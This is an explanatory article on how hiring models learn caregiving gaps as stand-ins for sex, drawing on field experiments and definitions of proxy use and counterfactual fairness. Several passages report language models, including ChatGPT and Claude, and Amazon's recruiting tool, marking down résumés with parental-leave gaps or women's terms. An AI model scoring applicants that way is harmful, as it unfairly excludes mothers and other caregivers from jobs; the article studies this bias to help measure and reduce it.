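# Can hiring models be trained to ignore stand-ins for protected traits? The case of caregiving gaps

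## Stand-ins for protected traits and how a hiring model learns them

A hiring model is any statistical or language model that scores, ranks or filters job applicants. The law in most countries forbids employers to choose between applicants on grounds such as sex, race or disability, which are known as protected traits. Keeping these traits out of the model's data gives only limited protection, because many other facts on a résumé are correlated with sex or race, and the model can use one of these facts, known as a proxy, in place of the trait. One such proxy is a caregiving gap, a period out of paid work spent caring for a child or another relative, which may be stated on a résumé or inferred from its dates.

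Imagine a woman applying for a payroll job after two years at home. She ran payroll for a mid-sized firm for six years and left when her second child was born. Her résumé gives the dates of her last job and a line explaining the break. The employer's software removes her name and pronouns to hide her sex from the hiring model. It also has to edit the explanation, since applicants often reveal their sex there. In the test applications that Nicks, Hardy and colleagues (2021) sent to British employers for *Facilitating return to the labour market with a novel CV format intervention*, the line read "Left to become a full-time mother and look after my children". Suppose the software changes "mother" to "parent".

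An applicant tracking system typically turns the file into a profile, and a model compares the profile with the job's requirements. If the model is a language model, it can return a yes or no, a numerical score, a verdict on each qualification, or a ranking against other candidates, according to *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026). Suppose the payroll applicant scores 61 out of 100, and the same résumé without the break would have scored 70. A human recruiter may still make the final decision, but a recruiter who reads only files that score above 65 will not see hers.

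The model subtracts nine points without having been instructed to. It may have learned to do this from past hiring decisions or from human writing in general, and the two sources work differently.

### Copying past decisions

A model built for one employer usually learns from that employer's records. Each record lists a past applicant's features and a label, such as "invited to interview" or "rejected", and training adjusts the model until its scores reproduce the labels as closely as possible. If recruiters used to invite 40% of qualified applicants without a caregiving gap and 25% of equally qualified applicants with one, the model will learn that difference. A logistic regression, the simplest kind of hiring model, would give the gap a weight of −0.69, which halves an applicant's odds of an invitation. Researchers call this problem label bias, because the error is in the labels rather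 than in how the model learns from them.

Less obviously, a model can learn to penalize caregiving gaps even when recruiters ignored them. Suppose there were 1,000 equally qualified past applicants, half of them women, and 100 of the women and ten of the men had a caregiving gap. The recruiters ignored the gaps but favored men, interviewing 40% of the men and 20% of the women. A model trained on these decisions with sex as an input would attribute the whole difference to sex and give the gap no weight. If the employer deletes the sex column, the model will count the gap against applicants, because 24 of the 110 applicants with a gap got an interview (22%), compared with 276 of the 890 without one (31%).

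| Past applicants | Invited by recruiters | Predicted by a model that cannot see sex |
|---|---|---|
| 490 men without a gap | 40% | 31% |
| 10 men with a gap | 40% | 22% |
| 400 women without a gap | 20% | 31% |
| 100 women with a gap | 20% | 22% |

Deleting the column helped most of the women, but it also created a penalty for caregiving that no recruiter had applied, and that penalty now applies to the ten fathers too. On average, the model predicts 29.2% for women and 30.8% for men, so this one proxy restores only a small part of the original 20-point difference. A real résumé contains many proxies, though, and a model can combine them.

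Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measure the combined strength of proxies by training a second model to guess the protected trait from the remaining features and using its accuracy as the measure. They also altered the training data of seven standard datasets in controlled ways: removing members of the disadvantaged group, flipping some of that group's good labels to bad ones, and strengthening or weakening the proxies. Removing people did less harm than the field had assumed, while biased labels combined with strong proxies did far more. The datasets cover income, credit, crime, employment status and medical images rather than hiring decisions, but the mechanism is the one in the table. A model fits biased labels better if it treats the groups differently, and proxies let it tell the groups apart.

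Résumés seem to contain many proxies even after heavy editing. Frermann, Njoto and colleagues (2023), in *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*, analysed 2,000 CVs and found that women used more verbs such as "assist", "learn" and "need" than men in the same occupation. In a follow-up experiment, models could tell a writer's sex from the wording after names and pronouns were removed. This does not prove that a hiring model uses sex, but it could learn to if its training labels favour one sex, as they quite possibly do. The University of Melbourne's *Entry barriers for women are amplified by AI in recruitment algorithms* describes a study in which a panel of 40 recruiters consistently preferred men's résumés to identical ones presented as women's, and even basic algorithms could mimic the preference.

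*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the project, describes the best-known case. Amazon had been building software since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team trained 500 models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon's engineers neutralised the terms they had found but had no guarantee that the models would not learn others. The company disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool also recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon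 said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### Picking up associations from text and instructions

Many employers now use a general-purpose language model instead of training their own. They give it the job description, the screening rules and the résumé, and ask for a judgment. The model wasn't trained on the employer's past decisions, but it was trained on an enormous amount of text in which people discuss careers, motherhood, commitment and "unexplained gaps". The associations in that text affect its scores unless later training removes them.

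Developers seem to have worked hardest on the most obvious associations. In 2023, Frermann and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate strong CVs in six occupations from 0 to 100, 30 times each, changing only the name and whether the CV showed a parental-leave gap. CVs with men's and women's names received equivalent scores, but the gap lowered scores in all six occupations, for both mothers and fathers. In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2023), Veldanda, Grob and colleagues added a line about two years of parental leave to real résumés and asked three models whether each résumé suited its job category. Names made no detectable difference for any model. The leave line made Anthropic's Claude significantly more likely to reject women whose résumés fit the job category, but had little effect on Google's Bard.

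The leave line did not change the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in that test either, which seems to conflict with the ChatGPT result. The most likely explanation is that the tests asked different questions. A yes-or-no answer about general suitability can stay the same while a score out of 100 drops by several points, and when there are many applicants, a drop of that size determines whose application gets read.

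All of these models are long out of date, and newer audits of names have found different results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 models for sex bias with more than 24,000 paired postings each. The only model from 2023 favoured men by 1.9 percentage points, and the later ones favoured women or showed no difference. Roy and colleagues, who varied names by race, ethnicity and caste, found little or no bias in four models. Neither audit tested career breaks. Training a model to treat Emily and Greg alike does not by itself teach it to treat continuous and interrupted careers alike. Bard's result suggests that whether a model penalises a gap depends on choices its developer made.

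The employer's instructions are the other source. A prompt that asks for "continuous recent experience" will lower the payroll applicant's score regardless of what the model learned in training. Software without a language model can do the same. *Gender and Careers in Platform-Mediated Work* (2025), a study of online freelancers, describes platforms whose visibility controls, activity requirements and rating systems penalise mothers for taking breaks to care for children.

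### Who takes caregiving breaks

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, so treating mothers and fathers alike, as ChatGPT did in 2023, may not be enough to make hiring fair. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait, such as marking mothers down for a two-year break but not marking fathers down for the same break. Disparate impact means a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group and is not justified by the needs of the job, even if the employer does not intend to discriminate. Deducting the same number of points for every caregiving gap looks neutral, but it falls more heavily on women if they have more of those gaps.

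The figure most often quoted in Britain, that women are 91% of returners, comes from Paull (2018), *Quantitative analysis of those returning to the labour market following a break*. Strictly, it describes potential returners, meaning people who had worked before, had been out of the labour market for at least a year to look after family or home, and expected or wanted to work again. Paull counted about 1.2 million of them in survey data from 2007 to 2017, and 84% were mothers with dependent children. Each quarter, 8% of the women and 9% of the men came back to the labour market, so women's share of actual returners should also be close to 90%.

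More recent figures measure different things, but all show caregiving affecting women's work more than men's. In the United States, Glynn (2026), in *Parents Need Childcare They Can Count On*, found that childcare had disrupted the paid work of 26.9% of mothers and 2.9% of fathers in 2022 and 2023. The count includes parents who worked part-time or left a job, but most were not working at all. In Spain, INE's *Module on conciliation between working life and family life* (2026) shows that 6.8% of women who had raised a child had taken both birth leave and a further leave of absence, against 0.8% of men. The gap is smaller in later life but doesn't disappear. Among Britons aged 50 to 64 who were neither working nor looking for work in 2025, home or family was the main reason for 18.1% of women and 7.7% of men, according to *Economic labour market status of individuals aged 50 and over* (2025).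 Because more women than men are out of the labour market at that age, the difference is about three to one as a share of everyone in the age group.

A long caregiving gap is strong evidence that an applicant is a woman, but it is hard to infer an applicant's sex from the lack of one, because most women at any given moment do not have a gap. In the invented pool of 1,000 above, women are 91% of the applicants with a gap and 45% of those without. A model can therefore seriously harm women with gaps while its average scores for men and women stay close together.

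### Where the gap also bears on the job

Some proxies are clearly unfair to use. Captaining a women's chess club is no more or less relevant to writing software than captaining any other chess club, so a model that marks it down is responding only to sex. Other features correlate with sex but also matter for the work, such as how recently an applicant used a particular payroll system. Tax rules and software change, and an employer may reasonably prefer someone who has kept up. *PopResume* (2026), an auditing method for language-model résumé screeners, builds on this distinction by separating the part of a disparity that arises through job-relevant qualifications from the part that arises through demographic proxies.

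The caregiving gap falls on both sides of that line, which makes it a hard test. *Parenthood Penalty in Russia* (2025) sets out the long-standing economic case for counting it, which is that mothers who interrupt their careers build up less experience and training than women who do not. This is partly true by arithmetic for the payroll applicant, who has six years of experience where she might have had eight, but it does not establish that she would do the job any worse. *BiasLab* (2026) found that ten language models all leaned towards the view that candidates with employment gaps perform as well as others, but the paper reports no known published study that had established whether they do. A model's stated opinion is in any case poor evidence of how it scores a résumé.

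The two meanings can be separated, at least in principle, because skills fade at the same rate whatever a person was doing instead of using them. If two years of childcare lower an applicant's score more than two years of unemployment or travel, stale skills cannot explain the difference. In a field experiment that Nicks and colleagues review, American employers responded less favourably to childcare gaps than to unemployment gaps of equal length. A model trained on such responses would learn the extra penalty along with whatever part of the penalty is legitimate.

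An employer who wants the payroll applicant judged on her payroll skills can remove the gap from the model's input, train the model on pairs of résumés that differ only in the gap, or constrain its scores so that people with gaps do not score lower. The gap would still leave traces elsewhere in her file, such as the date her last job ended, her total years of experience, and perhaps her choice of verbs. Can any of these methods end the penalty, or will the model relearn it from these traces?

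## What field experiments show about employers and caregiving gaps

A model trained on past hiring decisions will copy whatever penalty recruiters applied to caregiving gaps, so the size of that penalty matters. It is hard to measure from an employer's own records, because people who took time out to care for a child also differ from other applicants in how long they have worked, which jobs they apply for and what hours they want. Any of these differences could explain why fewer of them get interviews, so researchers have turned to invented applicants.

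### How a correspondence study isolates the gap

In a correspondence study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ in one respect and compare the replies. The usual measure is the callback, a positive reply such as an invitation to interview. The researchers randomly assign the versions to vacancies, so each version reaches roughly the same mix of generous and picky employers. With enough applications, a difference in callback rates can be attributed to the difference between the résumés.

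However, an experiment cannot quite change the gap alone. Someone who takes two years out must either have two years' less experience than a colleague without a gap or have started work two years earlier. The American and British experiments below kept experience equal, so they measure how much employers penalize the gap itself. The payroll applicant also had two years' less experience because of her break, so she could lose callbacks for both the gap and the missing experience.

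The method has other limits. It stops at the first reply, because an invented person cannot attend an interview. It also measures an average, since any single employer may have ignored an application for many reasons. *Hiring Discrimination in the Organisational Context* notes that researchers can rarely learn much about the employers without revealing the study.

### Two American experiments

Weisshaar (2018), in *From Opt Out to Blocked Out*, ran the experiment that comes closest to the payroll applicant's situation. In 2015 and 2016 she applied to 3,374 openings in five professional occupations across 50 US cities. Every applicant was a parent, and the name signalled a man or a woman. Some applicants still had a job, some had lost theirs in a layoff, and some had quit to look after their children. The last two groups had been out of work for the same 18 months. Weisshaar reports these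 callback rates:

| Applicant | Mothers | Fathers |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 15.3% | 14.6% |
| Laid off, 18 months out of work | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| At home with children, 18 months out of work | 4.9% | 5.4% |

Making every applicant a parent was important because employers may react to motherhood itself. In an earlier American laboratory experiment that Nicks and colleagues review, participants viewed women, but not men, less favorably if they had children. If only the stay-at-home applicants had mentioned children, the researchers could not have separated the penalty for the gap from a penalty for being a mother.

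The laid-off applicants make it possible to separate the penalty for being out of work from the added penalty for leaving work to care for children. Mothers who had been out of work for 18 months after a layoff had a callback rate 5.6 percentage points lower than employed mothers. The rate was another 4.8 points lower for mothers who had spent 18 months out of work for childcare. Stale skills might explain the first difference but not the second, since both groups had been out of work equally long. For fathers, the two differences were 5.8 and 3.4 points.

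In total, staying at home lowered mothers' callback rate by 10.4 percentage points and fathers' by 9.2, so employers penalised both about equally. Women as a group are harmed mainly because they take most of the breaks. In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, 100 of the 500 women and ten of the 500 men have a gap. If employers ignored sex and called back 15% of people without a gap and 5% of people with one, the average callback rate would be 13.0% for women and 14.8% for men. An employer who compared only those averages would see a difference of less than two points, even though a gap cuts a person's chance of a callback by two-thirds.

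Sex did matter directly in some cities. Where many people were looking for professional jobs, Weisshaar's analysis predicts a callback rate of 15.7% for employed fathers and 7.9% for employed mothers. Stay-at-home mothers had low callback rates everywhere, and stay-at-home fathers had somewhat lower rates in the competitive cities than elsewhere. These predictions come from a statistical model of city differences, so they are less certain than the overall rates, but they suggest that employers with many applicants to choose from penalise mothers even without a gap.

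In *Maternity breaks*, Tomlin (2022) tested a more routine job, administrative assistant. According to CSU Channel Islands (2022), he and his students sent about 400 résumés for posts around Los Angeles. Every résumé listed voluntary work as a "room mom" at a child's school, to show that the applicant was a mother. About 100 applicants had kept working, 100 listed their time as a stay-at-home mother, 100 left the gap unexplained, and 100 had worked in childcare while raising their own children. Each of the last three groups was about half as likely as the first to get a response.

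This result is harder to interpret because the childcare workers, who had no gap in paid work, did as badly as the women who had one. Perhaps the employers mostly wanted recent office experience. Tomlin concludes that employers treat a maternity break as unemployment rather than as relevant experience. That would conflict with Weisshaar's finding that a gap for childcare hurts applicants more than a layoff, but Tomlin had no laid-off applicants of his own and relied on callback rates from earlier studies.

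His sample is also small, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size. If the true response rates were 20% and 10%, for example, the difference between two groups of 100 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

### The British trial and the résumé without dates

The trial by Nicks and colleagues was much larger but found a much smaller effect. Between October 2019 and March 2020, they applied to 9,022 British vacancies in eight roles, from warehouse operative to finance manager. The applicant was always "Sarah Smith", a mother with nine years of experience who was about to move to the area. Each employer received one of four versions of her application. In these, she was still employed, had an unexplained gap of two and a half years, had the same gap with a line about looking after her children, or gave the number of years she had spent in each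 job instead of dates.

| Version | Any positive reply | Interview or offer only |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 35.0% | 17.8% |
| Gap, unexplained | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Gap, explained by childcare | 32.8% | 17.1% |
| Years of experience instead of dates | 37.7% | 17.9% |

The two-point difference between the employed applicant and the ones with gaps could easily be chance. Nicks and colleagues rightly warn that this does not prove British employers ignore gaps, but a trial of this size does limit how large the penalty could be. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of an explained gap runs from a slight gain to a loss of about five points, or one in seven callbacks, compared with the two in three that stay-at-home parents lost in Weisshaar's study.

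Explaining the gap made no difference overall, although the British government had been advising people to do it. It didn't help the mothers in Tomlin's study either. The explanation may have helped with part-time jobs, where it raised callbacks by 11.4 points, perhaps because employers expect mothers to want such jobs. But part-time jobs were only a tenth of the sample, and the researchers made 96 comparisons of this kind, so a few large differences would have appeared by chance.

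The résumé without dates had the highest callback rate, 4.8 percentage points above the résumé with an unexplained gap. Most of that advantage must have come from something other than hiding the gap, because the gap carried hardly any penalty, and the résumé without dates even did slightly better than the one showing Sarah Smith in continuous employment.

*Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps* (Kristal, Nicks and colleagues, 2023), a journal article, analyses the same 9,022 applications as the original report. It finds that dropping the dates raised callbacks by about 8%, whereas the original report gives 14.6%. Both figures are correct because they use different baselines. The 8% is relative to the employed applicant, and the 14.6% is relative to the applicant with an unexplained gap.

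The two papers also differ on whether the lead over the employed applicant is statistically significant. Kristal and colleagues report a lead of 2.9 points with a p-value of 0.038, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Nicks and colleagues report 2.8 points with a p-value of 0.051, which rises to 0.102 after they correct for multiple comparisons. The journal version adjusts for region instead of county and makes no such correction. Both analyses show a clear lead over applicants with a visible gap, but only a borderline lead over the employed applicant. Neither finds a significant penalty for the gap, so the trial doesn't support Kristal and colleagues' description of the format as "eliminating employment gap penalties".

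Dropping the dates seems to have helped because readers are bad at adding them up and give applicants more credit when a résumé states the total. Kristal and colleagues ran follow-up experiments online, using résumés with no gap. In one, 761 British employees read about an applicant with ten years of experience. Those who saw dates remembered 8.4 years on average, and those who saw the number of years remembered 9.4. The second group also rated the applicant about two points higher, on a scale of 1 to 100, for moving to the next stage. Stating the number of years helped about equally for men and women, and for people with five or 15 years of experience. A hiring model may not be bad at adding up dates, so hiding them from it may not have the same effect.

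Nicks and colleagues suggest another explanation, that employers got in touch to ask for the missing information. Their breakdown of the replies fits this rather well. Requests for a phone call, tests and other intermediate steps rose by 3.1 points, while interviews and offers rose by only 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. A call asking when Sarah Smith had last worked might well have counted as a positive reply. The researchers also skipped vacancies whose application forms required employment dates, so the trial provides no evidence about employers whose software requires them.

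### The reasons employers give

A correspondence study records what employers do but not why. To investigate the reasons, D’hert, El Haj and Baert (2025), in *Couldn’t Care Less*, ran a survey experiment with 260 recruiters in Flanders. Each recruiter read five short profiles of invented candidates and rated, from 0 to 10, whether they would recommend an interview and a job offer. The reason for the career break and its length varied at random, as did sex, age, hobbies and a line about availability. The recruiters knew they were taking part in research and that no real job was at stake.

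On a 100-point scale, recruiters rated former caregivers 7.9 points lower than employed candidates for an interview and 6.9 points lower for an offer. They rated unemployed candidates 17.5 and 16.7 points lower. These numbers apply to breaks of less than a year. A break of one to three years lowered the interview rating by another 5.2 points, so the payroll applicant's two years at home would lower hers by about 13 in total. Recruiters treated men and women alike, and whether the candidate had cared for a child, a parent or a partner made no significant difference.

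The recruiters' main worry was availability. They rated caregivers as no more available than the unemployed, and people who had stayed home with their own children as even less available, although the profiles did not mention whether caring duties continued. They also expected caregivers to be less committed and to have lost some skills, but they judged the unemployed more harshly on both counts. They saw no difference in competence between caregivers and employed candidates, and thought caregivers were warmer. *Not a Lucky Break* (D'hert, Lippens and Baert, 2024) reported a similar pattern from an earlier survey experiment, in which recruiters credited caregivers with social skills but doubted their flexibility.

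Americans seem to worry more about commitment. Weisshaar also ran a survey in which people compared two résumés. They rated laid-off and stay-at-home parents as equally capable, and both as less capable than employed parents. But they thought the stay-at-home parents were less reliable, less deserving of a job and much less committed than the laid-off ones. British employers who answered a government call for evidence gave more practical reasons, saying that returners' skills were out of date and that they could not offer flexible hours. In *The Discriminatory Potential of Modern Recruitment Trends*, a German recruiter says "the commitment is lacking, and they're out" about candidates who have a sizeable gap and did no further education during it.

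None of the experiments on caregiving gaps tested employers' beliefs about returners against job performance. Correspondence studies cannot do so, because their applicants are fictitious, and surveys of recruiters measure only what recruiters think. A company's performance records would not easily settle the question either. If the company demands more of returners than of other applicants, it will hire only the strongest returners, and their records will overstate how well returners would perform on average.

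There are some reasons to doubt that these beliefs are accurate, though. The Flemish recruiters expected less skill loss from caregiving than from unemployment, even though neither group had been working in their occupation. The only belief that researchers checked against a fact was how much experience the résumé stated, and readers of résumés with dates underestimated it by more than a year and a half.

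Reassurance doesn't seem to reduce the penalty for caregiving much. Describing a candidate as flexible or adaptable raised the Flemish recruiters' ratings of caregivers, but it helped employed candidates about as much, so the difference between them remained. Weisshaar's *Employment Lapses and Subsequent Hiring Disadvantages* (2022) tested similar reassurances on a general American sample, and D'hert, El Haj and Baert describe their effect as limited. Either people do not believe such statements, or the beliefs that recruiters report do not fully explain the penalty.

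### Why the results conflict

A caregiving gap reduced an applicant's callbacks by half to two-thirds in the American field experiments, but by little or nothing in the British one. The British researchers counted almost any sign of interest as a callback, which might have hidden a penalty at the interview stage. But the penalty stays small and statistically insignificant when they count only interviews and offers, so the broad definition probably doesn't explain the difference from the American results.

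The type of job explains a little more. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent 36,880 applications from invented new graduates and found that callback gaps vary with the tasks a job involves. They did not study caregiving, but there may be a similar pattern in the British data. For administrative assistants, the job Tomlin tested, employed applicants got callbacks 20.4% of the time and applicants with an unexplained gap only 14.2%. However, this is one of eight roles, with about 280 applications per version, and the difference just misses statistical significance even before correcting for multiple comparisons. In the high-skill roles, which are closer to Weisshaar's professional jobs, an explained gap lowered the callback rate by only about one percentage point. So the mix of jobs might reconcile the British trial with Tomlin's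 result, but not with Weisshaar's.

The length of the gap would predict the opposite result. D'hert, Baert and Lippens (2026), in *Unemployment, inactivity, and hiring chances*, pooled nearly 67,000 fictitious applications from seven countries and found that unemployment hurts applicants' chances only after about 12 months, and hurts them more as it continues. Sarah Smith had been away from work for a year longer than Weisshaar's parents, so she should have done worse.

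National custom seems the most plausible explanation. Kristal and colleagues cite figures showing that more than 70% of British women who had worked full-time spend between six and 18 months out of paid work after a birth, so British recruiters see such breaks often. The United States has no national paid parental leave, and American recruiters may be more likely to see 18 months at home as a choice of family over career. However, no one has tested this explanation by sending the same résumés to employers in both countries.

 

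The design of the British trial may also have hidden part of a penalty. The employed Sarah Smith still had a job in Nottingham but promised to move within two weeks, and Nicks and colleagues suspect that some employers doubted she would. That would have lowered her callback rate, which was the baseline for measuring any penalty.

Flemish recruiters preferred caregivers to the unemployed, while American employers did the reverse. Surveys can differ from real decisions, but Weisshaar's survey produced the same order as her field experiment, so the method alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The wording might explain it, because her unemployed applicants had been laid off, which is plainly not their fault, while the Flemish profiles gave no such reason for unemployment.

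A survey of American adults, *Perceptions of pandemic resume gaps*, supports this reading. Respondents chose continuously employed candidates 38.5% of the time, unemployed candidates 31.2%, and those who had stopped work to supervise a child's online schooling 31.5%. They did not penalize caregiving more than unemployment when the pandemic was the obvious cause of both breaks.

### Which numbers to compare a model with

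Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on a hiring model and compare the results with those from human employers. Ratios are better for this comparison than percentage-point differences, because callback rates differ so much between studies.

| Comparison | Callbacks with a caregiving gap, relative to the other group |
|---|---|
| Weisshaar, mothers, against employed mothers | 0.32 |
| Weisshaar, fathers, against employed fathers | 0.37 |
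| Weisshaar, mothers, against laid-off mothers | 0.51 |
| Weisshaar, fathers, against laid-off fathers | 0.61 |
| Tomlin, mothers, against employed mothers | about 0.5 |
| Nicks and colleagues, mothers, against employed mothers | 0.94 |

For a model that screens professionals in the United States, Weisshaar's ratios are the fairest benchmark, though they are a decade old. The comparison with laid-off parents is the most informative because it holds time away from work constant and so isolates the penalty for caregiving. For a British model, the best figure is 0.94, with a plausible range from 0.86 to slightly above 1. Tomlin's result is so imprecise that it can serve only as a rough check for clerical jobs.

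These ratios are based on who gets a reply, so the matching figure for a model is the share of résumés it passes on to a recruiter. A drop in score can't be compared with them until the employer sets a cut-off. The nine points the payroll applicant lost put her below a cut-off of 65 but would not put her below one of 50. The Flemish ratings look more like a model's scores, but a nine-point difference in a recruiter's ratings need not mean the same as one in a model's scores.

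The benchmarks also cover only people who are out of work when they apply. In a Swedish experiment that Nicks and colleagues review, nine months of current unemployment reduced callbacks by about 20%, but earlier spells did not reduce them. A model that marks down a mother for a break she took ten years ago may therefore penalize her more than the employers in any of these studies would.

Matching human employers is a low standard. A model could reproduce Weisshaar's ratios exactly and still reject most of the stay-at-home parents it would have accepted without the gap. A UK government study of returners recommends that employers not let software automatically reject CVs with gaps, and that they ask about an unexplained gap before rejecting anyone for it.

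## Deciding what "ignoring" a caregiving gap requires

An employer might want a hiring model that does better than human recruiters and ignores caregiving gaps. But "ignores" can mean at least four things, and a model can ignore the gap in one sense while penalising it in another.

Formulas make the differences easier to see. Let G be 1 if an applicant has a caregiving gap and 0 if not. Let X be everything else on the résumé, and let f be the score the model computes.

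### Four targets

The simplest target is blindness, which means that the gap is not an input:

score = f(X)

A model can ignore a caregiving gap by never receiving it and scoring only the rest of the résumé. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) discusses the same idea for protected traits and shows that withholding them can create unfairness. In its example, an insurer predicts accidents from the colour of a person's car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. A model given only the colour overcharges that group. A linear model that is also given race can subtract the part of the preference for red that comes from race and charge the group fairly.

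A stricter target is that nobody could recover the gap from what the model holds. If K is everything the model holds about an applicant, then:

P(G = 1 | K) = P(G = 1)

Someone who knew all of K could guess who has a gap no better than someone who knew only how common gaps are. No score computed from K could then differ on average between people with and without gaps. This condition is hard for a résumé to meet. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, warn that almost any trait becomes predictable once a model has enough inputs, so forbidding every input that helps predict a trait would rule out most models. To meet the condition for the payroll applicant, the employer would have to hide her job dates and probably her years of experience.

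Invariance means that changing the gap alone does not change the score:

f(X, 1) = f(X, 0) for every X

An auditor can test this with a counterfactual pair: two résumés that are identical except for the gap. The model that gave the payroll applicant 61 instead of 70 misses this target by nine points. A blind model always meets the target, and so does a language model whose input mentions the break but whose score doesn't depend on it.

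The last target, parity, compares groups rather than pairs. It requires that caregivers do as well on average as everyone else:

average of f where G = 1 equals average of f where G = 0

Comparing women with men instead can give an employer a very different answer. In the earlier pool of 500 women and 500 men, raising the callback rate for women without a gap from 15% to 17.25% would make the women's average rate equal to the men's, but the rate for the 100 women with gaps would still be 5%.

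### How the targets disagree

A new example shows how far apart the targets can be. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 have a caregiving gap. Some résumés also contain a signal that has no value for the job, perhaps a turn of phrase. Past recruiters paid no attention to the signal, but they did penalise the gap:

| Applicants | With the signal | Without the signal | Past callback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with a gap | 136 | 64 | 4.9% |
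| 800 without a gap | 64 | 736 | 15.3% |

Everything here is invented except the callback rates, which are those of the stay-at-home and employed mothers in Weisshaar's experiment. She also reports the experiment in LSE's *Stay at home parents face a big job market penalty* (2018).

Suppose a model's score is its estimate of an applicant's chance of a callback. If the employer deletes the gap from the training data, the model will learn that people with the signal got fewer callbacks, because 68% of them have a gap. It will predict 8.2% for applicants with the signal and 14.5% for those without it. The table compares this model with four others.

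| Model | Blind to the gap | Gap unrecoverable | Invariant | Parity | Average score with a gap / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the gap | No | No | No | No | 4.9% / 15.3% |
| Never sees the gap, uses the signal | Yes | No | Yes | No | 10.2% / 14.0% |
| Uses the signal, adds points for a gap | No | No | No | Yes | 14.0% / 14.0% |
| Sees both, uses neither | No | No | Yes | Yes | 13.2% / 13.2% |
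| Sees neither | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13.2% / 13.2% |

The model that is not given the gap would pass any test with counterfactual pairs, yet it still gives people with gaps lower scores on average. The model that adds points for a gap achieves parity but disadvantages the 64 people who have the signal and no gap, who get the lowest score of anyone, 8.2%. The model that receives both features and uses neither shows why recoverability is poor evidence of a penalty, since it has enough information to identify every caregiver but scores them all like everyone else.

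Parity in hiring rates can also hide a penalty. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) describe a hypothetical employer that hires 6.0% of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5.2% of those without, which looks fair or even favorable to those with convictions. But nearly all the men and almost none of the women have convictions, and the employer strongly prefers men. If convictions were assigned at random, the employer would hire 3.5% of people with one and 12.5% of people without. Parity could similarly hide a penalty for caregiving gaps if applicants with gaps are stronger candidates in other ways.

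### When a model uses a stand-in

The model that relies on the signal meets two of the four targets, so it helps to define what is wrong with it. Datta and colleagues define a model as using a proxy when some step inside it is strongly associated with the trait and affects the model's output.

They illustrate this with a bank that chooses borrowers by postcode. If it lends only in the mostly white postcodes, it is using postcode as a proxy for race. It is not doing so if it lends in one mostly white postcode and one mostly black one, even though it could have inferred race from the same data. A more devious bank could offer loans in the white postcodes and also to anyone who shows little interest in a loan and so is unlikely to accept. Its offers might then show no overall association with race, but its model would still contain a step that sorts people by race. To find that step, an auditor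 would need access to the model's inner workings, not only its decisions.

Both conditions are matters of degree. For a step V and a trait T, the strength of the association is:

d(V, T) = 1 − [H(V | T) + H(T | V)] / H(V, T)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if V and T are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. To measure influence, the auditor replaces an applicant's value of V with that of another applicant chosen at random and records how often the decision changes. The auditor also sets a threshold for each measure.

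In the running example, the association between the signal and the gap is 0.18. If the employer passes everyone who scores above 10%, the decisions of the model that isn't given the gap depend entirely on the signal, and swapping the signal changes the decision 32% of the time. The association between caregiving gaps and sex is only 0.05 in the earlier pool of women and men, even though 91% of the people with gaps were women, because the formula also takes into account how little the absence of a gap reveals about a person's sex. An auditor who set the threshold at 0.1 would flag the signal as a proxy for the gap but would not flag the gap as a proxy for sex.

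Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict income from a dataset of about 48,000 people, with sex removed. The first variable in the tree was relationship status, which includes "husband" and "wife". Their method easily detects a proxy like that, but it can miss a large number of weak proxies that matter only in combination, and an edited résumé is likely to contain proxies of this kind. A person also has to judge whether each proxy use is acceptable.

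Researchers disagree about what counts as a proxy. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, found that some call any correlated feature a proxy, some also require the model to use it, and some require the model to use it because it predicts the trait. He concludes that no single definition is correct, but the third is useful here. The signal in the running example clearly meets it, because it predicts callbacks only by predicting the gap. Years of experience are harder to classify, because a model might use them to judge skill, to detect a gap, or both.

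### Comparing the applicant with herself as a man

Counterfactual fairness, the definition that Kusner and colleagues propose, starts from the person rather than the feature. A score is fair to a woman if it would have been the same had she been a man, along with everything that would have followed from that. In simplified notation, where x is her actual résumé:

P(score as a man = s | x, woman) = P(score as a woman = s | x, woman) for every s

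The calculation has three steps. First, the analyst uses her file to infer the background factors that her sex did not cause, such as her talent for the work. Second, the analyst changes her sex in a model of how the world works. Third, the analyst recomputes the rest of her résumé and her score.

This goes much further than changing the name on a résumé. Had the payroll applicant been a man, he would probably have kept working when the second child was born, so he would have no gap and eight years of experience instead of six. If the hiring model awards two points for each year, he would score 74. Removing the nine-point penalty for the gap would raise her score only to 70, so the model would still be unfair to her by this definition.

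The surest way to meet the definition is to use only information that sex does not influence, but a résumé contains little of it. The alternative is to estimate sex's influence and subtract it. Kusner and colleagues tried subtraction and a related method on data from 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades without the influence of race or sex. The typical error was 5% to 6% larger than that of a model that used all the information. The larger drawback is that the model of the world has to include assumptions that no experiment could fully check, because nobody can observe the career the payroll applicant would have had as a man.

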